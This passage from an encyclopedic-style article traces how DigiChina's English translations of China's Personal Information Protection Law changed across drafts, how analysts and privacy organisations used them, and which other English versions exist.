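| Automated decisions | Rights to an explanation and to refuse if the person believes the influence is major (Article 25) | The same rights if the influence is major, and a ban on unreasonable price differences (Article 24) |

The standard contract first appeared in the second draft. It limited companies' freedom to negotiate but gave them a clearer idea of what the CAC would accept.

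The second draft also complicated the role of separate consent. In the first draft, Article 30 on sensitive information applied only where a company relied on consent. Articles 24 and 39 had no such limit, so a company that shared or exported data to perform a contract would apparently have needed separate consent anyway. The second draft added a sentence to Article 13 under which companies don't need consent if they have another legal basis. The final law kept that sentence along with the separate-consent rules for sharing and exports, and its text doesn't make clear which prevails.

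The law did little about government access to data, which had worried Shi in 2019. Its rules cover state bodies, but the first draft already excused them from notice and consent where these would impede their official duties. WilmerHale's *China Promulgates New Personal Information Protection Law* (2021) concluded that the PIPL draws on the GDPR but lacks its protections against the state. The final version states that the law is based on China's constitution. WilmerHale thought this gave privacy rights more authority, although people in China can rarely rely on the constitution in court.

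Creemers and Webster's English translation of the final law probably still contains some of Shi's work, although DigiChina never recorded who translated which articles. Some of the 2020 wording remained in the second draft, where the English of Article 39 is identical to the corrected first version. Lee and colleagues (2021) noted in *Seven Major Changes in China’s Finalized Personal Information Protection Law* that much of the draft language hadn't changed in substance before the law passed.

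### Use and criticism of the translations

Lee's article is the clearest example of an analyst using the October 2020 translation. She linked to it, cited its articles by number and explained its vocabulary to readers who knew the GDPR. But she was writing for DigiChina, so her article doesn't show that the translation had reached a wider audience.

The evidence of outside use is better for the final text. IAPP, the association that certified Shi, offers DigiChina's translation to privacy professionals in its resource centre. NPC Observer links to the translation and recommends DigiChina's guide to the law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, writes of "handlers" and of activities with "a major influence on individuals". Both phrases match DigiChina's English, which suggests that the Forum's analysts worked from that version.

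Several English versions of the law are available besides DigiChina's, including one from China Law Translate, another translation project. The Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), a European project that follows Chinese standards, issued *Personal Information Protection Law* (2021), a translation with an introduction, on the day the law passed. *China's Personal Information Protection Law* (2021), from the business news service China Briefing, came with a full English translation and a table comparing both drafts with the final law. There is no sign that any government adopted DigiChina's version as a standard text.

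The known criticism of DigiChina's wording comes from the project's own corrections. Besides the change to "separate consent", DigiChina revised its translation of the second draft three days after publication. It thanked Jamie Horsley for her comments and corrections but didn't list what she had corrected. Horsley had written for the project about how the law would apply to the Chinese state.
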